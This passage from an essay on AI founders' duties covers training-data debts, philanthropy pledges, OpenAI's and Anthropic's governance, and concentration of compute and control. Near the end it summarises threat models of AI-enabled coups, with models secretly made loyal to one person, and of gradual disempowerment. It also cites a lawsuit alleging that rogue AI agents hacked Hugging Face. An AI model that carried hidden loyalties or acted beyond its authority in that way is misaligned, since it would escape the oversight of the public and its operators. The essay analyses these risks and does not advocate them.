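AI companies also received other people's writing. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, an early large language model, describes a training mix of about three-fifths web pages from a public archive called Common Crawl, with the rest made up of pages that Reddit users had linked to, two collections of books, and Wikipedia. Millions of people wrote this material, and nobody asked their permission. Nozick's objection doesn't protect the companies, because in his story the person who never agreed to the scheme is the one who benefits, while here it is the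 writers who supplied the benefit.

The companies reply that people learn from books too, and a novelist who grew up reading Dickens doesn't owe him royalties. In June 2025 an American judge largely accepted a version of this argument, ruling that Anthropic could lawfully train on books it had bought. He did not excuse the company for downloading pirated copies, and that September Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement covering about half a million books, or roughly $3,000 each.

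The comparison with a reader seems weakest where the writers were taking part in a shared scheme. On Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions for free, people contribute partly because others do. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated in 2024 that activity there fell by about a quarter within six months of ChatGPT's release. The models had learned from the answers, and people then had less reason to write new ones. This is close to what Hart had in mind, since a company drew on a scheme that other people kept going, took on none of its burdens and left it weaker. The company presumably owes a contribution of the same kind in return, such as publishing useful material or paying to maintain the places where people share it.

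### Taxes, equal shares and the missing creditor

Founders and their companies pay taxes, which are how citizens normally share the cost of research, roads and courts. On the fair play principle this is a strong objection to any further debt, because the principle asks only for a fair share and the legislature has set one. (Nordhaus's estimate of how little innovators keep doesn't settle her share, any more than being a popular doctor would entitle the man with the hose to water his lawn.)

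However, American income tax generally applies to a gain only when the owner sells. ProPublica calculated in 2021 that the 25 richest Americans had paid $13.6 billion in federal income tax over five years in which their wealth grew by $401 billion, or about 3.4% of that increase. This was legal, so a founder can say that she paid what the law required, but not with a clear conscience if she also lobbied against having to pay more. Her taxes also go to governments that may do nothing for a programmer in Lagos whose answers helped train her model.

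Another objection is that everyone received the same public benefits. The founder's bankrupt rival used the same roads and courts. Elizabeth Warren gave the popular reply in 2011, while running for the Senate. She said that factory owners moved their goods on roads that others paid for, so they should keep a large part of what they made and pass some on to the next generation. It is reasonable to ask more of people who gained more from a shared system, but this applies to anyone equally rich, so it gives founders no special duty.

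A debt to the public gives founders a special responsibility only for benefits that they took and others couldn't. Special voting shares are one such benefit. Training data may be another, because although anyone could download Common Crawl, very few people could afford the computers to make much use of it.

The last objection is that a debt needs a creditor. Anthropic could pay for books because there was a list of them, with names attached. Nobody has a list of the people whose forum posts trained a model, and many of the researchers who built the early internet are dead. In the 1890s, the French politician Léon Bourgeois answered that everyone is born in debt to the earlier generations who built up a society's knowledge and tools, and that since we can't pay them, we pay their successors. That is a reason to maintain what one has used, but it doesn't set an amount or identify a particular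 recipient, so whoever pays chooses both.

### Carnegie's libraries

In his 1889 essay "Wealth", the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie argued that a rich man should live modestly, provide moderately for his family, and treat the rest as a trust fund to spend on the public during his lifetime. He wrote that a man who died rich died disgraced. He also supported heavy taxes on estates because he thought the community had a proper share in a great fortune. He gave away about $350 million and paid for more than 2,500 libraries.

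Carnegie also argued against simply paying higher wages. He thought that people given small sums would spend them mostly on their own appetites, and that a rich man with superior wisdom could do more for the poor than they would do for themselves. Three years later his company cut wages at its works in Homestead, Pennsylvania, and broke the union after a battle in which at least ten people died. Carnegie later gave the town a library, but the steelworkers had wanted wages and some say in how the works ran.

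Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford, objects in *Just Giving* (2018) that a large gift is an exercise of power, because the donor decides what the public will get and nobody can vote her out. The public also subsidises her choice. An American founder who gives away stock that cost her almost nothing avoids a federal tax of up to 23.8% on the gain, and can usually deduct part of the gift from her taxable income. This objection extends Friedman's complaint about executives who tax and spend to what they do with their own money.

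Reich would keep foundations. He thinks they can justify their existence by trying long, risky experiments that companies find unprofitable and governments find hard to defend at the next election. If the experiment works, a legislature can take it over. Carnegie did roughly this with his libraries, since he usually gave only the building and required the town to pay for the books and staff.

### What AI's founders have promised and paid

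The seven Anthropic founders have each pledged 80% of their shares to philanthropy. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) traces the pledge to a January 2026 essay in which Dario Amodei argued that people getting rich from AI have a responsibility to deal with its economic effects. He argues mainly from those effects and the danger of concentrated wealth, so he isn't claiming to repay anyone.

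The pledge is worth about $112 billion at the offering price. But the prospectus calls it a voluntary, revocable expression of intent, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), and in late November the founders had yet to settle the timing, the exact amounts or the recipients. They can't sell most of their stock for up to a year, but each sold about $280 million of shares in the offering, which is enough to start giving.

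Anthropic itself has made a separate, firmer commitment. Its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced a Public Benefit Fund, which now holds 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the company. Canelakes values them at about $74 billion. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a baseline, which TechCrunch reported to be the offering price. All shareholders bear the cost through smaller stakes, and the company made the plan subject to their approval.

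The Fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic owns outright. Anthropic says it chose this form for the flexibility to make unusual payments, such as direct distributions to particular groups of people. The Fund is also not bound by the rule that American private foundations must pay out about 5% of their assets a year, which would be $3.7 billion of its $74 billion. Anthropic has promised not to use the shares for lobbying or political donations. It has not yet published details of who will run the Fund or a timetable for payments.

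About half of Anthropic's staff have also pledged shares, which TechCrunch values at about $23 billion, and the company's matching contributions could add $53 billion. Counting all of these schemes, Anthropic says roughly 20% of the company is dedicated to the public good, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. Much less money has been paid out so far. Anthropic has committed $50 million to Bay Area nonprofits through 2027, and the first $500,000 went to a food bank, a homeless shelter and two other local causes.

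The OpenAI Foundation, which owns about 26% of OpenAI, has paid out more. Its largest grant up to September 2026 was $100 million to a coalition that helps people get treatment for hepatitis C, according to Entrevue's *OpenAI finance la constitution de bases de données médicales*. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for open scientific datasets, and the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) listed $50 million for 163 American nonprofits.

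Entrevue reports that the OpenAI Foundation has a giving target of $1 billion for the year. *OpenAI基金会资助两百多个组织，具体都投了啥项目？* (理财随手记, 2026) claims that the foundation approved that much within eight months and had paid several hundred million, up from about $41 million in 2025. That article carries a notice that an AI wrote it from public information, so its figures need a better source. Even $1 billion would be only 0.4% of the foundation's stake, which Entrevue values at $250 billion, though most of the stake is in shares that are not yet publicly traded.

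The foundation's directors choose its grants and have legal control of the company. None of this is a founder's personal repayment, because Altman never owned the stake. The community grants answer part of Reich's objection. They are unrestricted, and recipients can use any company's AI tools or none, so the foundation chooses the organisations but they decide how to use the money.

### Whether a gift can pay for power

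Suppose Beth, whose emergency-room program has no rivals left, gives $1 billion to the hospitals that use it. If she owes them money because she overcharged them or used their records without paying, the gift may settle the debt. But the hospitals still can't switch to another program, and no regulator can inspect hers. The gift may also make the hospitals less likely to complain, because an administrator who hopes for another grant will hesitate to report a flaw.

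The Anthropic pledge shows that founders can give away wealth without giving up any control. The founders' controlling share has no economic rights, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), so giving away 80% of their stock does not reduce their vote. A founder who fulfilled the whole pledge would still have ten times the stock needed to stay in Founder LLC, worth about $4 billion at the offering price.

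Zuckerberg's wealth and votes are harder to separate, because his special shares generally lose their extra votes when he sells them or gives them to someone outside his control. In 2015 he and his wife, Priscilla Chan, pledged 99% of their Facebook shares to good causes. The next year the company proposed a class of non-voting stock that would have let him give shares away without losing control, but dropped the plan in 2017 after shareholders sued. Meta's current plan for Class C shares would let him do much the same.

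These gifts may do a great deal of good. Hepatitis patients need treatment whoever pays for it, and it would be foolish to turn down the money because the donor has too much voting power. But people can reasonably ask to be able to refuse, correct or replace someone with unaccountable power, and donations don't give them any of those abilities.

A gift could help if it paid for something that limits the giver. Beth could irrevocably endow a team of inspectors, let the hospitals choose its members, and let the team examine her program. The inspectors could then find and publish flaws she would rather hide, but they couldn't make her fix them unless she also gave up some control.

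## Promises to benefit humanity and the duties of trustees

Beth could limit her own power only by doing something she couldn't later undo, and people ordinarily do that by making a promise. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic raised money and hired staff while saying that they were working for humanity. Google featured its motto, "Don't Be Evil", in its 2004 prospectus, but Ortutay (2026) points out in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the words weren't legally binding. The kind of duty such statements create determines what they commit a founder to.

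### Promises, roles and trusts

A founder who says she will look after something could be making a promise, taking on a role, or becoming a fiduciary. A fiduciary holds power on someone else's behalf and must use it loyally and carefully for their benefit.

| | Who may claim performance? | Who may release her? | What counts as a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | The person she made it to | That person | Not doing what she said, even if no harm follows |
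| Role | The people the job serves, and whoever gave it to her | Whoever gave it to her; she can also resign after a proper handover | Falling below the job's ordinary standard |
| Fiduciary duty | The beneficiary, or somebody acting for the beneficiary | The beneficiary, once fully informed, or a court | Disloyalty or carelessness, even if the beneficiary loses nothing |

The 1726 English case *Keech v Sandford* shows how strict a fiduciary duty can be. A trustee held the lease of a market for a child. When the lease ran out, the landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took a new lease for himself. The court made him give the child the lease and the profits. The judge admitted it might seem hard that the trustee was "the only person of all mankind who might not have the lease". But he reasoned that if trustees could keep leases their beneficiaries were refused, they would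 not try very hard to renew them for the beneficiaries. A trustee who profits from her position therefore can't defend herself by saying that somebody else would have taken the profit.

A promise to humanity doesn't fit easily into the table. T.M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), explains promises by the assurance they give. If I knowingly lead you to count on my doing something, and you want that assurance, I have to do it unless you release me. Most of the world's 8 billion people never heard what OpenAI or Anthropic promised, so they can't have counted on it. Those who did hear include donors, employees who turned down other jobs, customers, and perhaps officials who thought a law could wait. A founder's promise to humanity is mostly a promise to these people about how she will treat everyone else.

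### Beth and Dana

In another country, Dana runs a program just like Beth's. She also has no rivals and has the same control over her company's votes. Beth always said she was in business to make money. Dana told donors and doctors that clinics in poor districts would always have the program free. The donors gave her $40 million, and the doctors joined at half their usual pay. Ten years later, both founders start charging every clinic the full price.

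Beth may be acting meanly, but she made no promise about poor clinics. Dana's donors and doctors can insist that she keep her word, and they can easily tell that she has broken it because the clinics have received a bill. The donors and doctors could also agree to release her from the promise. But they can't do so on behalf of clinics that heard it and dismantled their old way of sorting patients, because Dana led those clinics to rely on her too.

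If Dana had promised only to benefit humanity, she could say the fees will pay for a better program. Even a promise this vague would forbid her to decide purely by profit and call the result a public benefit afterwards. Anyone who gave her money or labour because of the promise could fairly ask her to explain the new price, but they would find it hard to prove she broke her word.

### What OpenAI took on

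OpenAI started as a nonprofit in December 2015. It announced that it wanted to advance AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Under its founding certificate, it was not organised for anyone's private gain.

Because OpenAI was founded as a charity, its commitment to benefit humanity was more than a promise. Musk, who gave $38 million according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), could have released OpenAI from a promise made to him personally. But once donors have given money to a charity, they generally can't release it from its purpose, even if they all agree. A state's attorney general normally enforces that purpose on the public's behalf, so someone can demand that the charity fulfill it even if the charity never promised the public anything.

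In 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, a statement of principles separate from the legal document that created the organisation. Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice president for research, wrote most of it, according to Time. The Charter states that "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." That sentence doesn't specify who could enforce the duty or release OpenAI from it. Because OpenAI was a nonprofit, its directors had a legal duty to its charitable purpose with or without the Charter.

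OpenAI also makes a promise that is much easier to test. It says it will stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. It gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. The promise is unusually definite, but OpenAI still decides which rivals are safety-conscious enough to qualify, and companies rarely judge their rivals that favorably.

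OpenAI's nonprofit set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise more money. It capped early investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and the nonprofit's board kept control. That board dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. In a letter then threatening to leave, staff wrote that the directors had told OpenAI's leaders that destroying the company "would be consistent with the mission".

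The remark shocked people, but it fairly describes a fiduciary duty to humanity. If a company exists to serve a purpose, its directors could in principle have to close the company to serve that purpose. This does not settle whether dismissing Altman served the purpose. A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in 2024, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than a concern about product safety, and concluded that Altman's conduct had not required it.

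According to Time, Altman returned after pressure from venture capitalists, staff who held valuable equity, and Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor. Those staff had heard OpenAI's promises to benefit humanity, and they stood to lose a lot of money if the directors acted on them. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, left the board and later wrote that self-regulation becomes unenforceable under strong profit incentives without outside oversight.

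### Changing the terms

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. It dropped the second half of this plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. They let a revised restructuring go ahead that October, on conditions that included these:

- The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
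- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' returns.
- A safety committee of the Foundation can stop the company from releasing a model.
- OpenAI has to notify the attorneys general before it makes major changes to its governance.

Charity law makes the attorneys general the right people to negotiate with, since nobody else can easily speak for the public. The safety condition is also stricter than ordinary public benefit law, which requires directors to balance the mission against profit. The obvious weakness was the overlap between the Foundation's board and the company's, which makes it difficult for the Foundation to supervise the company. When the restructuring closed, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the company's board. The conditions gave the Foundation a year to find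 a second director who did not.

Musk asked a federal court to undo OpenAI's restructuring, remove Altman and award $150 billion in damages, according to the Free Press Journal. He argued that Altman and Greg Brockman had broken a charitable trust and enriched themselves. OpenAI's lawyers replied that no binding agreement required it to remain purely a nonprofit, according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026). They also produced evidence that in 2018 Musk had accepted that OpenAI would probably need a profit-making arm, SFist reports.

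On 18 May 2026 a nine-person advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding. Because Musk sued in 2024, his charitable trust claim, which had a three-year limit, failed if the harm came before August 2021. His unjust enrichment claim had a two-year limit and failed if the harm came before August 2022. He had testified that suspecting someone might steal your car is different from having it stolen.

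So the court never decided whether OpenAI had broken its founding commitments. Time limits protect defendants from old claims whose evidence is no longer reliable, and have little to do with whether anyone did wrong. If Musk did agree to a profit-making arm, that would weaken his own complaint, but it couldn't release OpenAI from its duties to other donors or to the charity's purpose.

The verdict left OpenAI's structure unchanged, and Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. The appeal International Business Times described in July was a different one, by his company xAI, over alleged theft of trade secrets.

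California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who had negotiated the 2025 conditions, sued both the OpenAI Foundation and the company on 16 November 2026, according to International Business Times' *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he accuses them of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law, and calls OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive. OpenAI answers that he has singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. No court has tested the allegations yet.

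Both accusations concern general duties, so neither depends on a duty to humanity. The promises matter here because people may have believed them. Bonta wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If a court counted each of the 80 or so incidents he alleges as one violation, each defendant would owe about $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. Courts can count violations in other ways, though. He also wants OpenAI to give up profits and change how it works, which would matter far more.

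### What Delaware asks of Anthropic

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation and never had a charity's assets to protect. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor, used Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter to explain to Ortutay how this could matter. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to police public debate, refusing his offer would have breached their duty to shareholders because it was so high. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have also weighed the effect on the public.

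They could also have sold to him. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told Time in 2024 that the form gives a board "a flexibility, not a mandate", and that he knew of no way for the public to sue. The statute is slightly stricter than he suggested, because it requires directors to balance the three interests. But under it, directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit.

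Shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement if together they own at least 2% of the company. If the shares are listed, $2 million worth is enough when that is less than 2%. At Anthropic's offering price, $2 million bought about 24,000 shares, so a campaign group could buy enough shares to sue, which it couldn't have done before the company listed. Winning would be much harder, because if the directors informed themselves and had no conflict of interest, their decision stands unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it.

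The company must also report to shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its purpose. The statute doesn't require it to publish the report or have an outsider check it. Sarah Kreps of Cornell told Ortutay that people inside Silicon Valley might not ask the right questions about what "public benefit" means, so the company's own report may not be a very demanding test.

### Who guards the purpose?

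Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to settle who should choose its directors. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023) describe it as a purpose trust, which serves an aim rather than particular beneficiaries. As Anthropic's outside lawyers, they helped design it, so they know it well but aren't neutral. Anthropic picked the first trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors after consulting the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the arrangements are meant to insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company.

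The trust elects three of the seven directors outright, and the shareholders, whom the founders can outvote, elect three others. The remaining seat formally belongs to the trust's side, but Ortutay reports that the board's nominating committee must agree to any appointment or removal. The founders are likely to control that committee, and KSL reports that Daniela Amodei is on it.

If the trustees think a new model is too dangerous to release and Dario Amodei disagrees, they can't order him to wait. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* finds nothing in the prospectus that lets them dismiss him directly. They can replace their three directors with people who share their view, but those directors need a fourth vote to stop the release or dismiss him, so the contested seventh director probably decides. If that director sides with the founders, the trustees can't fill the seat with someone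 else without the committee's consent.

If the trust did win, the founders could try to abolish it, which takes the agreement of all seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, told NPR that founders and employees could ally to neutralise the trust in a dispute over safety. Mowshowitz also concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that founders and employees together can overrule it.

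Under the rule, any one founder could save the trust by refusing to help abolish it, even though no founder can set Anthropic's course alone. A founder who recruited people by pointing to the trust has promised them at least that refusal, and can't blame the other six if the trust is abolished.

In 2023 the lawyers described a different override, which they called a kind of failsafe. A large enough majority of stockholders could amend the trust without the trustees' consent. Requiring all seven founders to agree protects the trust better against outside investors, but the trust exists partly to check the founders. Under the 2023 agreement, the company could also enforce the trust, as could groups of stockholders who had held enough stock for long enough. Neither would obviously act on behalf of a person in Lagos who owns no shares and thinks the trustees have become too close to the company.

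The trust's most visible work so far has been choosing people. It elected Jay Kreps, who runs the data company Confluent, to the board in May 2024. Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025) reports that the trust appointed Reed Hastings a year later. According to the timetable in Time, the trust was entitled to a second seat in July 2024 and a third that November, so it seems to have been slow to use its power. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, became a trustee in 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

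*Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that a former employee told The Verge the trust had no meaningful power. That may be too harsh, because trustees who choose sensible directors may never need a public fight, and they will have more power once enough founders have left. But a list of appointments can't show whether the trustees would oppose the founders if doing so would cost Anthropic billions of dollars.

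On the day the shares began trading, Amodei himself promised that Anthropic would pace its training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". Employees and investors who heard this can fairly hold him to it. But Anthropic decides when it is confident, so outsiders will struggle to identify a breach. Mowshowitz had read the October prospectus as making most of the company's pacing plan depend on the rest of the industry. Anthropic could follow both that plan and Amodei's promise if it thinks it can make its models safe at roughly the industry's speed, but the two will conflict if it ever doubts that.

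### For whom are managers trustees?

Lawyers were debating whom corporate managers should serve in the early 1930s. Adolf Berle argued in *Corporate Powers as Powers in Trust* (1931) that managers hold all their powers for the benefit of the shareholders. He worried about insiders who used those powers to enrich themselves. E. Merrick Dodd replied in *For Whom Are Corporate Managers Trustees?* (1932) that business has a social service to perform as well as a profit to make. He quoted Owen D. Young, the head of General Electric, who considered himself the trustee of an institution, with obligations that extended to workers, customers and the public.

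Without dismissing workers and customers, Berle replied in 1932 that lawyers shouldn't give up the duty to shareholders until they could offer a "clear and reasonably enforceable scheme of responsibilities to someone else". Otherwise managers would be free of the old duty without having a new one. In 1954 he conceded that Dodd's view had won, at least for the time being, but his warning is still a good test of any founder who claims to serve everyone.

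Jack Balkin, a Yale law professor, has tried to pass that test by limiting the "someone else" to a company's users. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), he argues that companies such as Facebook resemble doctors and lawyers because they know a great deal about their users, who know little about them and have to trust them. The companies should therefore owe their users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. They could still sell advertising, but couldn't use what users had revealed to manipulate or betray them.

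Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that the directors of such companies already have a fiduciary duty to shareholders. If a company makes its money by keeping users on the site and selling their attention, it can't be loyal to both users and shareholders. Doctors don't usually face this conflict, because they aren't normally paid to keep their patients ill. Khan and Pozen also feared that calling dominant companies fiduciaries would make them look good and distract legislators from reducing their power. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2019 that he found the idea of information fiduciaries intuitive, which may suggest that he expected it to change little.

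Balkin answered in 2020 that directors must pursue profit within the law, so a statutory duty to users would come first, as a food company's duty not to poison people does. That resolves the legal conflict, but companies would still be tempted to put profit ahead of users. Zuckerberg's control of Meta doesn't remove the legal conflict, because shareholders who can't outvote him can still sue. Anthropic and OpenAI have less of an excuse for putting profit first, because they chose to be public benefit corporations, and Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that its mission may lower their returns.

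Balkin's duty is owed only to users. It would protect a teenager from Instagram misusing her messages, but not an illustrator who loses commissions to an image generator she has never used. The AI founders have claimed to act for people like the illustrator too, which makes Berle's demand harder to meet.

### A trustee for everyone

When almost 200 American chief executives promised in 2019 to serve all their stakeholders, the Council of Institutional Investors replied that "accountability to everyone means accountability to no one". Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita asked the companies which person or body had approved the promise. Only one of the 48 that answered said its board had approved it, which suggests that the others didn't expect the promise to change much.

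The objection is even stronger when the beneficiary is humanity. Holding back a powerful model lets Anthropic protect people from attacks that use it, but releasing it would help researchers looking for a cure. A trustee for all those people can defend either decision, and may come to believe that humanity's interests are usually close to her own. Ann Lipton, a law professor at Colorado, told The Verge that people either trust Anthropic's founders and trustees to balance society's interests or they don't. A fiduciary duty fails its purpose if the beneficiary can only choose whether to trust the trustee.

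Part of the reply is that courts have supervised duties to a purpose for centuries. For example, no individual owns a charity for the relief of the poor, and the poor disagree about what would help them, so someone else, usually the attorney general, has the legal right to complain. OpenAI's Foundation has such an overseer. Anthropic's purpose trust could have one if it gave an independent person the money, information and legal standing to enforce the trust on the public's behalf.

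Courts applying fiduciary law seldom measure how much good a trustee has done. They check whether she had a conflict of interest, disclosed it, kept proper accounts, and informed herself before deciding. The court in *Keech v Sandford* didn't need a theory of the child's welfare to see that the trustee had kept the lease. Similarly, we can see that a founder with more than $20 billion of stock has a large interest in releasing a profitable model without knowing what would be best for humanity. Anthropic accepted this reasoning when it gave its trustees no financial stake. Under Delaware's statute, however, owning shares doesn't by itself give directors a conflict when they balance profit against the public benefit, which weakens the test that would be easiest to apply.

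This reply makes a duty to everyone partly enforceable. Such a duty can stop a trustee from enriching herself or deciding carelessly, but it can't settle what an honest trustee should do when safety and cures conflict, or explain why she should be the one to decide. Under Roman law, someone who repaired an absent neighbour's roof without being asked had to do the job properly, finish it and account for what he had spent, but he gained no authority over the house. Similarly, a founder who declares herself humanity's fiduciary takes on duties but gains no right to humanity's obedience.

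### What the promise adds

Beth and Dana both have to warn hospitals about dangers that only they can see, and both have to control the risks they create. Dana's promise also requires her to keep the poor clinics' program free, even when this prevents no emergency. It gives particular people the right to complain if she breaks it, and it takes away some of her excuses. She can't tell the clinics that a rival would have charged them too, because she gave them her word as a reason to choose her over a rival. Nor is she excused if the promise becomes expensive to keep, because that is what the clinics wanted protection from. She might be excused if keeping it would bankrupt the company and leave every hospital without a program, but she would have to show the clinics the accounts and look for the smallest change that would prevent this.

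Holding Dana to her promise is fair because the promise brought her $40 million and years of cheap labour, while Beth had to pay market rates. It may still seem to punish a founder who meant well and discourage others from making promises. OpenAI and Anthropic similarly attracted people who might not have worked for a company whose only stated aim was profit. Zuckerberg made fewer such promises about AI, so he owes less on this ground, but he still has duties because of his power and the risks he creates.

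How much a promise adds to a company's responsibility depends mostly on how specific it is. A general promise to benefit humanity gives employees a reason to ask difficult questions. OpenAI's commitment to help a rival that comes close to building AGI first could one day oblige it to stop competing, if someone other than OpenAI could judge whether the conditions had been met.

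## How concentrated control over AI is, and how that changes the duties

Control over a technology is concentrated when few people can make the decisive choices about it and others can't easily go elsewhere. Beth's duties are heavy because the hospitals can't leave her, and critics of AI's founders often write as if everyone were in the hospitals' position. We need to measure control over models, computing power, money and decisions separately, because a company with the best model could rent its computers from a rival whose own model is mediocre.

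### Who has the best model

Competition looks strongest among AI models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Between then and June 2026, the lead changed 17 times, and the typical leader lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

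That count is of models rather than companies, so it includes times when one OpenAI model overtook another. On Epoch AI's scores, OpenAI seems to have led from August 2025 to June 2026 except for about three weeks, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro led. The margins are also tiny. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scores 161.0, and either score could be wrong by several points. No company dominates, but the same few keep changing positions in the ranking. The AI Now Institute, which campaigns against the power of large technology firms, complained in 2025 that the list of important companies had hardly changed in two years.

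All the leaders have been American. By Epoch AI's count, Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download and run the models. The best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones in the first part of 2026, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap had widened slightly since the previous October. In cybersecurity the gap is six to seven months, according to an October entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

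A business that dislikes its AI supplier can therefore switch to another good model, or run a free one that would have ranked near the top a few months ago. Its position is more like that of Ana's customers than Beth's.

### Who has the chips and the money

Epoch AI estimates from incomplete data on chip sales that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. All but Oracle planned to spend a combined total of about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to a Financial Times count that Tom's Hardware reported after the first quarter. The largest AI data centre in operation, Colossus 2, belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX.

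Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power each of five leading developers had in use, rather than owned, in December 2025, measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents. The last column adds who controls each company's votes a year later.

| Developer | Chips in use (millions) | 90% range | Who can win an ordinary shareholder vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | No founder; a foundation appoints the board |
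| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Page and Brin together |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Any four of seven founders |
| Meta | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Zuckerberg |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Musk |

OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their computing power. Anthropic rents some from SpaceX and Google, which compete with it, so its founders, who have firm control of the votes, have much less control of the machines. There is also a lot of capacity outside these five companies. Epoch AI thinks most AI computing power probably doesn't go to the top developers, though it expects they could take a much larger share within a few years.

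Decisions are the most concentrated of the four. As few as eight people (Page, Brin, Zuckerberg, Musk and any four of Anthropic's founders) could settle ordinary shareholder votes at four of the five companies. Customers can choose among several suppliers, but that doesn't help someone who objects to these companies building dangerous systems at all, because she would still be exposed to the risk if she stopped using all their products.

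### People who could refuse

In March 1920, soldiers occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp head of the German government. The unions called a general strike, civil servants ignored his orders, and the central bank refused to give him money. He gave up after four days. Rulers have always needed the cooperation of many people who can refuse it, such as train drivers, clerks and soldiers.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this protection. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a small group trying to take power no longer has to persuade or frighten those people. Whoever trains the systems could make them loyal to one person, perhaps secretly. If a single company or government has much better systems than anyone else, nobody may be able to resist.

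Suppose an illegal order needs *n* people, any of whom can stop it, and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing. The order goes through with probability 0.95ⁿ, which is about 0.6% with a hundred people and 77% with five. Real people don't decide independently, since one refusal encourages others and one execution discourages them, but an order that needs fewer people is still easier to carry out.

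Company leaders also depend on their staff. Google's employees used that leverage to help end the company's part in Project Maven, while OpenAI's staff used it to get Sam Altman his job back, defeating a board that was trying to control him. A founder who controls the shareholder vote and has AI systems that can do her researchers' jobs needs much less from either shareholders or staff.

The coup argument implies that founders have a duty to have outsiders test their models for hidden loyalties, and not to let any one person, themselves included, give the most capable systems secret instructions. Davidson and his co-authors also want several parties to have access to strong systems.

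Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how people could lose influence without anyone plotting to take it. Employers listen to workers partly because they need their labor, and governments listen to citizens partly because they need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI becomes cheaper than people at one job after another, each employer or ministry has an ordinary reason to switch to it. The paper argues that the resulting loss of human influence could end in an existential catastrophe even without a sudden leap in AI's abilities. Governments that live on oil money are a partial precedent, as they can often ignore citizens whose taxes they don't need.

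No founder could stop such a process alone, and one who insisted on employing people might lose business to one who didn't. Young's account of shared responsibility therefore fits better than the example of a lone rescuer. It requires founders to work with others to change the rules, for instance so that people keep a vote, an income and a right to appeal to a human official when their labour is no longer worth much.

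### A lead that grows by itself

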